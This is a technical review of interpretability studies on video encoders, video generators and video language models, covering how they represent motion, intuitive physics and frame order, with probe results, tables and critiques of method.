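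A different kind of measurement also supports the claim that motion has no single axis. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) compared 1,200 real SSv2 clips with reversed, mirrored or slowed copies. They measured whether each alteration shifts the features of every clip by the same vector, on a scale where 1 means the shift is identical and random vectors would score about 0.001. V-JEPA 2.1 scored between about 0.03 and 0.17, so the change is partly shared but mostly differs from clip to clip. The image encoder SigLIP stayed below 0.002 for mirroring and speed, and reversal can change only the order of its tokens. ViCLIP, a video encoder trained to match text, also had no shared vector for reversal or mirroring, even though it relates frames by attention. The training objective or data must therefore matter as well as the architecture.

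### Does this rule out a physics engine?

Some cognitive scientists think that people predict how objects move by running something like a video game's physics engine, which stores each object's position and velocity in compact variables and uses them for many purposes. Others think people rely on separate rules of thumb. Joseph and colleagues argue that their results favour the second view for video encoders, and give five reasons of unequal strength.

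The argument against compact variables has the strongest evidence. Both the strict steering test and the SSv2 measurement suggest that the code is spread over many dimensions, though the exact number is uncertain. The argument against shared variables is based on the angles and the attention table, and only the table provides much support.

They also argue that a physics engine would derive acceleration from velocity, whereas the probes could read acceleration as early as velocity. But in the acceleration clips, the ball always starts at rest and accelerates steadily, so its average speed is exactly proportional to its acceleration. A probe that reads average speed therefore also reads acceleration. Clips with varied starting speeds would separate the two.

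Another reason Joseph and colleagues give is that speed and direction fit the layers better than horizontal and vertical velocity do, but a physics engine could store velocity in either form. Their last reason is that direction spreads over patches across the frame instead of staying with the object. Spreading it loses nothing in a clip with one ball. The more important test is whether the network keeps two balls' directions separate, and the weak CLEVRER fits leave that open. As they acknowledge, none of the experiments involves contact or forces, yet a physics engine would be most useful for predicting collisions. So the encoders seem to lack the kind of simple linear readout an engineer would build, but they may still have a reusable model of motion.

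### Comparing training methods on 51 scenes

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, asked whether the way a model is trained affects how readable physics is inside it. They probed three generations of V-JEPA, two of VideoMAE and the video generator LTX-Video at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their depth. They used a linear probe and a small feed-forward network (MLP) on averaged tokens, and an attentive probe on the full sequence of tokens.

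Their first benchmark was IntPhys 2, in which every scene has two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, and random scores achieve this one time in six. The second was a set of paired clips from Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), where both members of a pair must be classified correctly. The best layers gave these results in percent, averaged over three training runs of the probe:

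| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

VideoMAE scores highest on IntPhys 2, but it leads V-JEPA 2 by an average of only four scenes. Punzo and colleagues had 51 scenes left for the test after setting others aside for training and validation, so each scene is worth about two percentage points. In the one run for which they give separate figures, V-JEPA 2 got 40 scenes right and VideoMAE 39, and V-JEPA 2's other two runs must have averaged about 30.

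With only 51 scenes, small gaps between models could be due to chance. If two models disagree on 15 scenes, one has to do better on at least 12 of them before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, which is a difference of nine scenes or 18 points. By that standard, VideoMAE's 25-point lead over LTX-Video is probably real, but the order of the encoders is unknown. The study's significance tests don't settle that order, because they compare repeated training runs on the same 51 scenes and so don't account for chance in which scenes were chosen. MVP has 989 test pairs, enough to support even V-JEPA's three-point lead over VideoMAE.

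To find out whether the probes depended on time, Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames or repeated a single frame, without retraining anything. For the attentive probe in that one run, the results were:

| Model | IntPhys 2 scenes correct, of 51: ordered | Shuffled | One frame | MVP pairs correct (%): ordered | Shuffled | One frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 34 | 20 | 8 | 95 | 72 | 11 |
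| V-JEPA 2 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 94 | 64 | 22 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 31 | 31 | 8 | 95 | 81 | 15 |
| VideoMAE | 39 | 27 | 9 | 92 | 70 | 16 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 32 | 24 | 10 | 91 | 57 | 15 |
| LTX-Video | 22 | 9 | 4 | 84 | 35 | 10 |

With a single frame, the encoders do no better than chance on IntPhys 2, which is 8.5 scenes. Several frames in the wrong order are often enough, and V-JEPA 2.1's score did not drop when the order was wrong. This makes sense for some violations, since an object that vanishes is present in some frames and missing from others, whatever their order. A model can therefore score well on IntPhys 2 by comparing still frames.

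As another control, Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probe on random labels, and its scores fell to around chance or below. This rules out less than they suggest, since no probe trained on random labels should do well on new clips. An attentive probe may still compute the answer itself. Training the same probe on an untrained encoder would address that concern, and the jump from 48 to 95 percent on MVP makes that test worth running.

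The study's results on depth are compatible with the emergence zone, but it compared only four layers, too few to confirm it. With the MLP probe on IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 was at chance (16 percent) a quarter of the way through the network and reached 54 percent at three quarters. On MVP, however, its final layer was the best of the four, so the decline towards the output may depend on the task and the probe.

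### The same question for video generators

LTX-Video is a diffusion transformer. It starts from noise and removes it over many steps, running the whole transformer at each step. It works on a compressed version of the video, which a separate network called a VAE produces. To probe such a model on a real clip, researchers first have to make the clip partly noisy.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) ran the generator's steps backwards from the clean clip. With linear probes on averaged tokens, three generators matched or beat V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE on IntPhys and a similar benchmark, InfLevel. The smallest, WAN-1.3B, averaged 81.3 percent, against 71.4 for V-JEPA 2 Large. Probes on the compressed video alone performed at chance, so the transformer must have made the information readable.

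LTX-Video's poor showing in the study by Punzo and colleagues conflicts less with this result than it seems to, because LTX-Video fell behind there only with attentive probes. With linear probes, it matched the best encoders on IntPhys 2 and came first on MVP. WAN's ten-point lead is also partly due to the scoring, which averages over all layers. An encoder that scores 50 percent in the first third of its layers and 82 percent in the rest would average 71. On IntPhys 2, Esmati and colleagues themselves found generators and encoders about equal, all between 55 and 68 percent per clip.

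The generators' best layers lie deeper than the emergence zone, at layer 22 of 30 in WAN, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX-2B and 17 of 28 in LTX-2B. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, also probed CogVideoX-2B and found the strongest signal at layer 10, though that signal was much weaker. They used clips from seven video generators, which people had rated for physical common sense. The probe ranked a plausible clip above an implausible one 64 percent of the time at best, and only 54 percent on average when they trained it on one generator's clips and tested it on another's. Much of what the probe learned was evidently specific to one generator's mistakes.

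The layers where motion is most readable are not the ones that matter most for the output. When Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of WAN at a time during generation, plausibility fell most for noise around layers 3 to 5. This is partly expected, since every later layer inherits an early error. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an encoder's main computation happens in its emergence zone.

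### How generators match points across frames

To draw a moving door, a generator has to keep track of which patch in frame 9 shows the handle from frame 4. Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, looked for this matching in the attention layers. They take the query vector $q_1(p)$ at a point $p$ in the first frame and find the place in frame $j$ whose key fits it best:

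$$\hat p_j=\arg\max_{x}\; q_1(p)\cdot k_j(x).$$

They then compare the resulting path with that of a standard point tracker. In CogVideoX-2B, queries and keys matched points more accurately than the layers' output features did, and a few layers in the middle of the network did most of the matching. Matching improved as the model removed noise, then weakened slightly in the last steps. In some other layers, a point's best match was simply the same place in every frame, even when the object had moved.

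Nam and colleagues also tested whether the matching layers affect the video. They blocked attention between frames in three of these layers, which degraded the motion, and steered generation away from the degraded result. Raters preferred the motion in the steered videos to that in ordinary ones in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 59 percent with the larger CogVideoX-5B.

Whole layers are too coarse a unit for finding where motion is most readable. *When and What to Match in Diffusion-Based Point Tracking* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined single attention heads in Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo 1.5. In every layer, at least one head tracked points better than all the layer's heads combined. The paper describes three heads in detail, using cases where the point had moved at least 64 pixels. One head's best match was within 16 pixels of the correct point 88 percent of the time. A second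 responded to the whole object. The third pointed to the original coordinates every time, so combining it with the first makes the match less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues also found a timing error. The VAE's compressed frames show the scene slightly earlier than their position in the sequence implies, by about 1.2 frames in Wan2.1. Correcting this error alone raised the chosen head's tracking accuracy from 50.1 to 60.3 percent. The same error could affect probing studies that line up a generator's layers with frame-by-frame labels.

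In generators, broadly as in encoders, information about time is clearest in the middle layers, a minority of heads have specialised roles, and the last layers are less useful. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) suggests why this might be so in a generator. Layers 10 to 25 of the model it examines compute nearly the same features at every denoising step, while the last two layers change from step to step and seem to fill in detail within each frame.

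The agreement doesn't extend to the mechanism. Matching a handle across frames gives two positions, which the network would still have to subtract to get a direction. Joseph and colleagues measured how far V-JEPA 2's heads attend but didn't test whether they attend to the same physical point across frames. Running the matching test on the local heads near layer 8 would show whether the encoder's code for direction starts from such matches.

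## How can a motion feature be told apart from a series of positions?

Joseph and colleagues used linear probes to decode the direction of motion from V-JEPA 2. The encoder may have had a feature for "moving left", or the probe may have combined features for "ball here" and "ball slightly further left". Li and colleagues describe this ambiguity as the coupling problem. A set of static features could usually produce the same activations as a feature that seems to encode motion, so successful decoding doesn't show that any single feature encodes motion.

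Their No-False-Positives test checks only whether a feature's value could depend on the object's current position alone. It does not determine what the feature encodes.

### Static features and a moving ball

The test uses 3,000 synthetic videos of a white ball on a plain grey background. Only the ball's position $(x_t,y_t)$ changes, so it determines everything visible in frame $t$. Each video combines a starting position with a motion profile, which lists the velocity in every frame. The horizontal position is the starting value plus the displacement so far, $x_t=x_0+s_t$, and likewise for $y$.

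A feature here is a direction in activation space. Its activation $\psi_t$ is the dot product of that direction with the vector of the token that contains the ball's centre. For a sparse autoencoder feature, a ReLU follows. If the centre is off screen, $\psi_t$ is zero. The feature is static if a single function $G$ gives its activation in every frame of every video:

$$\psi_t=G(x_t,y_t).$$

Li and colleagues compare this activation with a motion concept $\tau_t$, such as the ball's speed in frame $t$. The statistic is the covariance of the two within a video of $T$ frames:

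$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\psi_t-\bar\psi)(\tau_t-\bar\tau).$$

If the mean of $C$ over all videos differs from zero by more than chance allows, the feature is not static.

The guarantee requires starting positions that are uniformly distributed and independent of the motion. They must also satisfy the coverage condition, meaning that in every frame of every video, the ball's possible positions include the whole screen. The starting area therefore has to extend past each edge by at least the largest displacement. If the screen is 14 metres wide and no ball moves more than 5 metres, starting points must run from −5 to 19 metres. Some balls then never come into view, but their videos stay in the set.

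### Why a static feature scores zero

The proof has four steps.

1. The deviations $\tau_t-\bar\tau$ add up to zero, so the term with $\bar\psi$ drops out and $C=\frac1T\sum_t\psi_t(\tau_t-\bar\tau)$.
2. Fix one motion profile and average over all starting positions. The profile doesn't depend on the start, so $\tau_t$ is a constant and $\mathbb E[C]=\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E[\psi_t](\tau_t-\bar\tau)$.
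3. For a static feature, $\mathbb E[\psi_t]$ is the average of $G$ over the starting area shifted by the displacement. The shifted area always contains the whole screen, and $G$ is zero everywhere else, so this average is the same number $\mu$ in every frame.
4. Therefore $\mathbb E[C]=\frac{\mu}{T}\sum_t(\tau_t-\bar\tau)=0$.

The result holds for each motion profile, so it also holds for any mixture of them.

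A one-dimensional example shows why the ball must be able to start off screen. The screen has three positions, 1 to 3. The ball has a speed of 0 in frame 1 and a speed of 1 in frame 2, which takes it one position to the right. The feature is static, and its activation is simply the number of the ball's position. With two frames and these speeds, $C=(\psi_2-\psi_1)/4$:

| Start | Positions | Activations | $C$ |
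|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off screen, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3, off screen | 3, 0 | −0.75 |

With full coverage, the four values cancel because the mean activation is 1.5 in both frames. Starting positions further out would only add zeros. If every ball has to start on screen, the first row drops out and the mean of $C$ is −0.08. If the ball also has to stay on screen, only starts 1 and 2 remain and the mean is 0.25, so a feature that responds only to position appears to respond to speed.

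A feature whose activation equals the speed (0 in frame 1 and 1 in frame 2 whenever the ball is visible) has a mean covariance of 0.19 over the same four starts, so the test can detect motion features as well as reject static ones. The test would fail if it used correlation instead of covariance, because the static feature's correlations in the four rows are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.5.

The videos in Joseph and colleagues' study don't fully cover the combinations of position and direction. Every ball starts in a central square 4 metres wide, and the fastest travel more than 4 metres, so a ball near the right edge late in a clip has probably moved right. A unit that responds to any ball in that area would look tuned to rightward motion. But this shortcut should work from the first layer onwards, whereas orderly tuning appeared only about a third of the way through the network. Position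 alone is therefore unlikely to explain the jump they found.

### How many features pass

Li and colleagues tested each of the 768 or 1,024 axes of the activation vectors, and then the features of sparse autoencoders trained on SSv2 clips, for five concepts: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, the size of the acceleration, and the angle of motion. The table gives the percentage of axes or features that the test flagged for at least one concept. The last column covers only the autoencoder features that gave a usable result on the ball videos, since most features never respond to such simple clips.

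| Model | Axes, early layer | Axes, middle layer | Axes, final layer | Autoencoder features, all | Autoencoder features, usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on SSv2 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 92.1 | 1.77 | 17.1 |
| VideoMAE | 67.8 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 2.80 | 30.1 |
| TimeSformer, fine-tuned on SSv2 | 57.3 | 47.0 | 55.5 | 0.21 | 14.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 51.3 | 83.6 | 28.7 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| DINOv2 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

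As expected, the test found no temporal features in the image encoder DINOv2. V-JEPA 2's middle layer is about as temporal as that of the fine-tuned VideoMAE, but judged by its final layer alone, V-JEPA 2 would seem the least temporal of the video models. This decline after the middle layer resembles the one that probes found for physical information.

The high percentages for axes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single axis mixes many kinds of information and even a slight influence from another frame makes it non-static. Attention across frames introduces such influence, and two-frame tubelets do so even before the first attention layer. Running the test on untrained networks would show how many of the flagged axes depend on training.

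In a synthetic experiment, the test detected very small amounts of motion content. Li and colleagues built artificial activation vectors of 768 numbers from known parts: five motion concepts, 100 values that stay constant within a clip, 50 that depend on position, and some noise. They then tested directions with chosen amounts of motion content. The test flagged none of the 200 directions without motion content, but it flagged all 20 directions in which motion made up 0.004 percent of the squared length. The share of flagged axes therefore measures how widely information about motion is spread, not how much of it there is.

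They also trained an autoencoder on these artificial vectors, and the test flagged 8 of its 6,144 features. On average, 58 percent of the squared length of these eight lay in the space of the five motion concepts, compared with 0.3 percent for the others. This is good evidence that the test still works on autoencoder features, but it is not evidence for the coverage condition, because the position-dependent values had a random sign in each video and would have cancelled even without that condition. The DINOv2 result is a better check on coverage.

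### What a flag leaves open

The test flagged most axes for the size of the acceleration, including 254 of the 294 in V-JEPA 2's final layer, but that doesn't mean they encode acceleration. Li and colleagues balanced the main set of videos so that the five concepts were almost uncorrelated. When they made speed and acceleration rise and fall together in a second set, the number of V-JEPA 2 autoencoder features flagged for speed went from 4 to 64, and 50 of the 64 also counted as acceleration features.

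Better videos can't fully solve this labelling problem. Suppose the activations are velocity times a direction $d_v$ plus acceleration times a direction $d_a$. For any number $\alpha$,

$$v\,d_v+a\,d_a=v\,(d_v+\alpha d_a)+(a-\alpha v)\,d_a .$$

Both sides describe the same activations but give different directions for velocity. Which direction encodes velocity depends on whether the second concept is listed as $a$ or as $a-\alpha v$, and the activations don't determine that choice.

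The test can also miss temporal features. Covariance captures only roughly linear relationships, and Li and colleagues used the angle itself rather than the sine and cosine that the direction probes predict. No axis in V-JEPA 2's final layer passed the test for the angle, but this is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode direction. The videos also show only one ball on a grey background, so the test cannot detect features for changes such as a hand closing or a room getting darker.

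A more awkward gap is that a feature tracking elapsed time can be non-static without being temporal in the sense Li and colleagues intend. By definition, a static feature has the same $G$ in every frame, so it can't depend on the frame number. But video transformers receive position codes, and a feature could detect "late in the clip" from such a code without using any other frame. That feature would count as non-static even though its content doesn't come from several frames.

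The proof offers no protection against this. In the three-position example, let the activation be 1 in frame 1 and 2 in frame 2 wherever the ball is visible. The mean of $C$ is 0.19, exactly the same as for the true speed feature. In general, if $h_t$ is the activation in frame $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the ball is on screen,

$$\mathbb E[C]=p\,\mathrm{Cov}_t(h_t,\tau_t).$$

A feature that only counts frames would pass the test on a video of a ball that speeds up, because the ball's speed also rises from frame to frame. This effect cancels over a whole set of videos if each concept has the same average value in every frame. Li and colleagues balanced the five concepts against one another, but neither the paper nor its appendices describe balancing them against frame number or testing a feature that tracks only time. DINOv2 can't serve as the control for this because it receives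 no information about when a frame occurs, and the artificial vectors had no component for frame number.

This could also help explain acceleration's puzzling lead. The paper defines acceleration in frame $t$ as the change in velocity from $t$ to $t+1$, but the last frame has no successor. If the calculation puts a zero there, average acceleration drops at the end of every clip, and any feature that marks the end would covary with it. That is speculation, but plotting each concept's average against frame number would quickly confirm it or rule it out.

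The repair looks easy. Li and colleagues balanced the concepts by solving ten linear equations for how often each of 4,000 candidate motion profiles should occur. Giving every concept the same average at all eight time steps would add 35 equations. Features for "late in the clip" and "ball at this position in frame 9" would then each have an expected covariance of zero over the whole set.

### Erasing the flagged features

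If models use temporal features to recognise actions, removing them should do more damage than removing others. Li and colleagues removed from every token's activation everything that lies along the directions of the flagged autoencoder features, with the same kind of projection as in iterative orthogonalisation. They then measured accuracy on 1,740 SSv2 clips, ten per class, and repeated the experiment with equal numbers of unflagged features. For TimeSformer they intervened one layer before the last, because its classifier reads only the classification token from the final layer. The accuracies in percent were:

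| Model | Features erased | None erased | Flagged | Weak signs of motion | No sign of motion | Random unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 109 | 62.9 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 62 | 68.1 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| TimeSformer | 16 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 45.5 | 49.0 |

Only VideoMAE behaved as expected. In V-JEPA 2, erasing features with no sign of motion did the most harm.

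A more targeted test used 35 pairs of classes that differ in a single aspect of motion, such as pushing something from left to right versus from right to left. Erasing the flagged features lowered two-way accuracy by 2.1 points for VideoMAE, 1.7 for V-JEPA 2 and 1.1 for TimeSformer, while erasing random features lowered it by 0.9, 2.2 and 0.1 points, respectively. Tripling the flagged activations changed SSv2 accuracy by at most half a point.

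Some individual features had large effects. When Li and colleagues forced one VideoMAE feature to an extreme value, 67 percent of predictions for a pair of spinning actions switched between "continues" and "quickly stops". But in V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, features with no sign of motion could also flip predictions this way, so the effect is not specific to temporal features.

The erasures may have left most of the motion information in place. They removed 109 of 768 dimensions from a model in which the test had flagged 92 percent of the axes as non-static. Repeating the test on the altered activations would show how many axes remain so. Until someone does that, the small drops in accuracy are weak evidence that motion features are unimportant.

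### Combining positions late

Li and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the final classifier builds the motion from static features. An encoder could supply "ball on the left" for an early frame and "ball on the right" for a late one, and the classifier could combine them into "ball moved right". Erasing motion features would then do little harm, because the model would not depend on them. Erasing position features would remove the information the classifier uses, which would fit the result for V-JEPA 2.

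Whether a classifier can infer motion from a series of positions depends on how it reads the tokens. If it receives only the ball's average position, it can't recover the order of the positions. A linear layer on averaged tokens, the usual classifier for a fine-tuned VideoMAE, can recover the order only if the encoder stores early and late positions in different features, which the layer can then subtract. But a feature for "position in an early frame" depends on the frame number, so it isn't static under the No-False-Positives test's definition, and the test may flag it. The test therefore doesn't fully rule out the possibility that the classifier infers motion from a series of positions.

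Assran and colleagues evaluate V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder with a more capable classifier, a probe of four transformer blocks that can itself relate tokens from different frames. The paper *DINOv3* (2025) applies a similar four-layer probe to image encoders that process each frame separately, including DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. On SSv2, with one clip per video, it reports 67.4 percent accuracy for DINOv2, 70.1 for DINOv3 and 73.8 for V-JEPA 2. Most of the accuracy on this dataset can therefore be reached with an encoder that has no temporal features.

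The work of Bagad and Zisserman on opposite actions shows how little machinery the combination requires. Their model, LiFT, takes DINOv2's vectors for 16 separate frames and compresses them into two: a static vector $z_s$ and a dynamic vector $z_d$. A decoder must reconstruct the vector of frame $t$ from the point

$$z_t=z_s+\frac tT\,z_d ,$$

so $z_d$ has to describe how the frames change over the clip. With 8.7 million trained parameters on top of DINOv2, LiFT distinguished opposite actions better than much larger video models, including VideoMAE. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those models, because Bagad and Zisserman usually averaged their output tokens, which can discard order. It still demonstrates that a small network can build a useful description of change from frames encoded one at a time.

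It is harder to show that video models work this way in practice. The original V-JEPA paper, *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), found that replacing a linear probe with an attentive one raised SSv2 accuracy from 50.1 to 69.5 percent. Much of that gain probably comes from choosing informative tokens rather than from late combination, because the same change added 24 points on Kinetics-400, where order matters far less.

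A readout that can't combine frames would give a clearer answer. One could train a linear probe to predict a ball's direction of motion from the single token that contains the ball at one time step. The videos would have full coverage and each ball would keep a constant direction, so neither its current position nor the frame number would indicate where it is heading. If the probe succeeds, the token must contain information from other frames, or from the other frame in its tubelet. One could then erase activation directions until no new probe of this kind can succeed, and measure SSv2 accuracy after that. If accuracy hardly fell, the model would have motion features that its classifier doesn't need.

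## How do video language models combine frames into an answer?

Many video language models are designed to work the way Li and colleagues suspected a classifier does, building motion out of frames that an encoder describes one at a time. An image encoder processes each frame separately, and a small network called a projector converts the results into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the frames in order, followed by the question. The main model in Kim and colleagues' *Map the Flow* takes 24 × 24 patch vectors per frame from CLIP and averages neighbouring ones to get 12 × 12. Each vector contains information from only one frame until the language model processes it, so all comparison between frames happens in the language model.

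### How the causal mask reveals order

The causal mask prevents frame tokens from attending to the question, so their representations are the same whether the question is about a door's movement or the colour of the walls.

The mask also makes order visible, even without position codes. Suppose each frame is one token holding one number, 0 for a shut door and 1 for an open one. Every frame token takes the plain average of the frames it can attend to, and the question token averages the two frames:

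| Clip | Mask | Frame 1 after one layer | Frame 2 after one layer | Question token after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (0, 1) | Causal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Closing (1, 0) | Causal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Opening or closing | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After one layer, the question token would hold 0.5 in every row. The order becomes detectable in the second layer because the first frame still contains only its own information, while the second frame also contains information from the first.

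*Causality Matters* (2025) reports that position codes have little influence on how video language models understand time, and that the models are sensitive to order because of the causal mask. These findings can't hold equally for all models, since Rahman changed Molmo2's answers by altering only the position codes.

### Blocking links and reading words

Attention knockout tests which links matter by cutting them while the model runs. The causal mask is a matrix $M$ added to the attention scores:

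$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V .$$

The causal mask's entries are 0 for permitted links and $-\infty$ for links to later tokens. The experimenter also sets the entries for other links to $-\infty$, such as all those from frame 8 to earlier frames. The softmax then gives these links zero weight and scales up the remaining weights. If a token's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, cutting the first link changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

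The usual measure is the relative change in the probability $p$ of the model's original answer:

$$\frac{p_{\text{knockout}}-p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\times 100 .$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 is a change of −25 percent, although the model would still give the same answer.

The logit lens reads intermediate states as words. To produce a word, a language model multiplies the last token's final vector by an output matrix $W$, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to the vector $h_i^{(l)}$ of any token $i$ at any layer $l$:

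$$P(\cdot\mid h_i^{(l)})=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(Wh_i^{(l)}\bigr).$$

If "open" gets the highest probability at layer 20 for a token covering the door, the lens decodes that token as "open". Training fits $W$ only to the final layer, so earlier layers may hold information in a form that the lens can't decode.

### Where the frames meet

Kim and colleagues used both tools on four models. They fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had been trained on images and text, on 874,000 video samples. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version and Mini-InternVL-4B in much the same way, and used VideoLLaMA3-7B without fine-tuning it. They took questions from five tasks in TVBench and analyzed only those that a model had answered correctly.

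Researchers stopped video tokens from attending to earlier frames across nine layers at a time, centring this window on each layer in turn. Doing this in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the answer on all five tasks. The original image model was mostly unaffected, so the video training must have taught the model to relate frames.

They then blocked all cross-frame attention in one half of the fine-tuned 7B model's 32 layers. Accuracy without blocking is 100 percent by construction, so pure guessing would cost 50 points with two choices and 75 with four. The last column divides the loss in the first half by that maximum:

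| Task | Choices | Points lost, layers 1–16 blocked | Points lost, layers 17–32 blocked | Share of the way to guessing, layers 1–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene transition | 2 | 18.0 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Action sequence | 2 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 40% |
| Action antonym, such as putting on or taking off a jacket | 2 | 24.1 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Moving direction | 4 | 44.8 | 1.7 | 60% |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | 60.8 | 1.2 | 81% |

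Links between frames matter most for questions about movement. In the open-ended format, the model correctly described a purple sphere as moving right, but it said left when the links were blocked. Blocking them does less harm to answers about scene transitions, plausibly because the question's tokens can draw information about a bedroom from an early frame and a street from a late one without any exchange between the frames.

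Further knockouts showed that, in the 7B model, information passes between frames mainly in layers 6 to 15, from the frames to the question's tokens in layers 6 to 20, and from those tokens to the last token in layers 16 to 25. Most of the information that reaches the last token comes from the words of the correct option. For questions about actions and scenes, information reaches those words directly from the video, while for questions about direction and counting, it first passes through the part of the question that names the object. The probability of the correct option starts to rise at about layer 20.

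The size of these effects varies a lot between models. On the antonym task, windows centred on layers 6 to 10 lowered the answer's probability by an average of 11 percent in the fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 61 percent in VideoLLaMA3-7B.

Kim and colleagues used the logit lens to count how often the 13B model's video tokens decoded to one of 19 spatial words, such as "door" and "cup", or one of 13 temporal words, such as "open", "sit" and "take". Spatial words appeared in very early layers and temporal words from the middle layers onwards. But a single frame can show an open door or a seated person, so the temporal words may not reflect information about time. Repeating the count with cross-frame attention blocked would show which of them depend on other frames.

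### Keeping only the useful links

As a check on the whole route, Kim and colleagues kept only the links that had mattered and blocked the rest. In the fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B, this suppressed 58 percent of all attention links. A control blocked the same number at random. The table gives accuracy in percent on TVBench and on TOMATO, another benchmark of temporal reasoning:

| Model | Links kept, millions | TVBench: all links | TVBench: selected | TVBench: random | TOMATO: all links | TOMATO: selected | TOMATO: random |
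|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuned | 10.8 of 25.7 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 40.1 | 30.2 | 29.2 | 23.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B, fine-tuned | 14.3 of 32.2 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 41.5 | 27.2 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B, fine-tuned | 29.6 of 74.6 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 41.0 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 11.4 of 19.9 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 22.2 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 13.9 |

These results cover all questions, including those the models get wrong. The researchers chose the layer ranges using TVBench's antonym task, so TOMATO is the more independent test, and the results for the selected links also hold there.

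Most of the saving comes from cutting links between different frames, which make up about 72 percent of the links in each layer of the 7B model when the input is 8 frames of 144 tokens. Allowing these links in only 10 of the 32 layers removes half of all the model's links, so the frames evidently need to exchange information in only about a third of the layers. The random control is less informative, because it also cuts links between the words of the question. Moving the permitted ranges up or down by five layers would be a stricter test of whether the chosen layers matter.

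### When frames hardly need each other

Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*. They divided attention into links between frames (temporal), links within a frame (spatial) and links from the text to the video, then blocked each kind in turn. They tested LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 32 frames per video.

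Blocking temporal or spatial links in every layer reduced accuracy only slightly on the benchmarks Video-MME, MVBench and EgoSchema. Blocking the text's access to the video reduced accuracy far more. Gou and colleagues conclude that the models understand space and time mainly by retrieving information from the video into the text, rather than through attention among the video tokens.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the video can influence the answer only through the links from text to video. Cutting them also discards everything the model computed among the video tokens, so that cut would do the most harm no matter where the model compared the frames.

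The choice of questions probably explains much of the conflict. GPT-4o did no worse on four MVBench tasks when Cores and colleagues shuffled the frames, so links between frames probably don't matter much for those tasks. Some of the models that Gou and colleagues tested kept up to 70 percent of their accuracy without seeing the video. Kim and colleagues found that blocking cross-frame attention on Video-MME consistently hurt action recognition but had a much smaller average effect on questions about spatial layout.

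In both studies, useful information mostly stops passing from the video to the text at a similar depth. Gou and colleagues could block the text's access to the video after 60 percent of the layers with almost no loss in performance, and in Kim and colleagues' 7B model the transfer ends at layer 20 of 32, or 63 percent.

The studies disagree more directly about the first layers. Gou and colleagues blocked temporal attention in layers 1 to 8 and dropped all video tokens after layer 18. This cut attention computation to 37 percent of the original, and LLaVA-Video lost 2.4 points on Video-MME and at most 0.3 on the other two benchmarks. In VideoLLaMA3-7B, however, knockout windows centred on the first five layers lowered the answer's probability on the antonym task by an average of 65 percent. Running the same temporal knockout in one model on both TVBench and MVBench would separate the effect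 of the questions from differences between models.

### Words that follow the frames

In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied versions of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. They replaced the tokens covering the object in question with an average image vector. On open-ended questions that the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100 to 17 percent, while replacing 500 random tokens left it at 93 percent. Replacing the object's tokens with its name brought accuracy back to 83 percent, so for these questions the model mostly needs the object's identity.

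With the logit lens, both object and action words became readable only in the middle-to-late layers, but Kim and colleagues had found spatial words in very early layers. The two studies used different models, videos and ways of counting, so their results do not yet establish the layer at which words appear in video language models in general.

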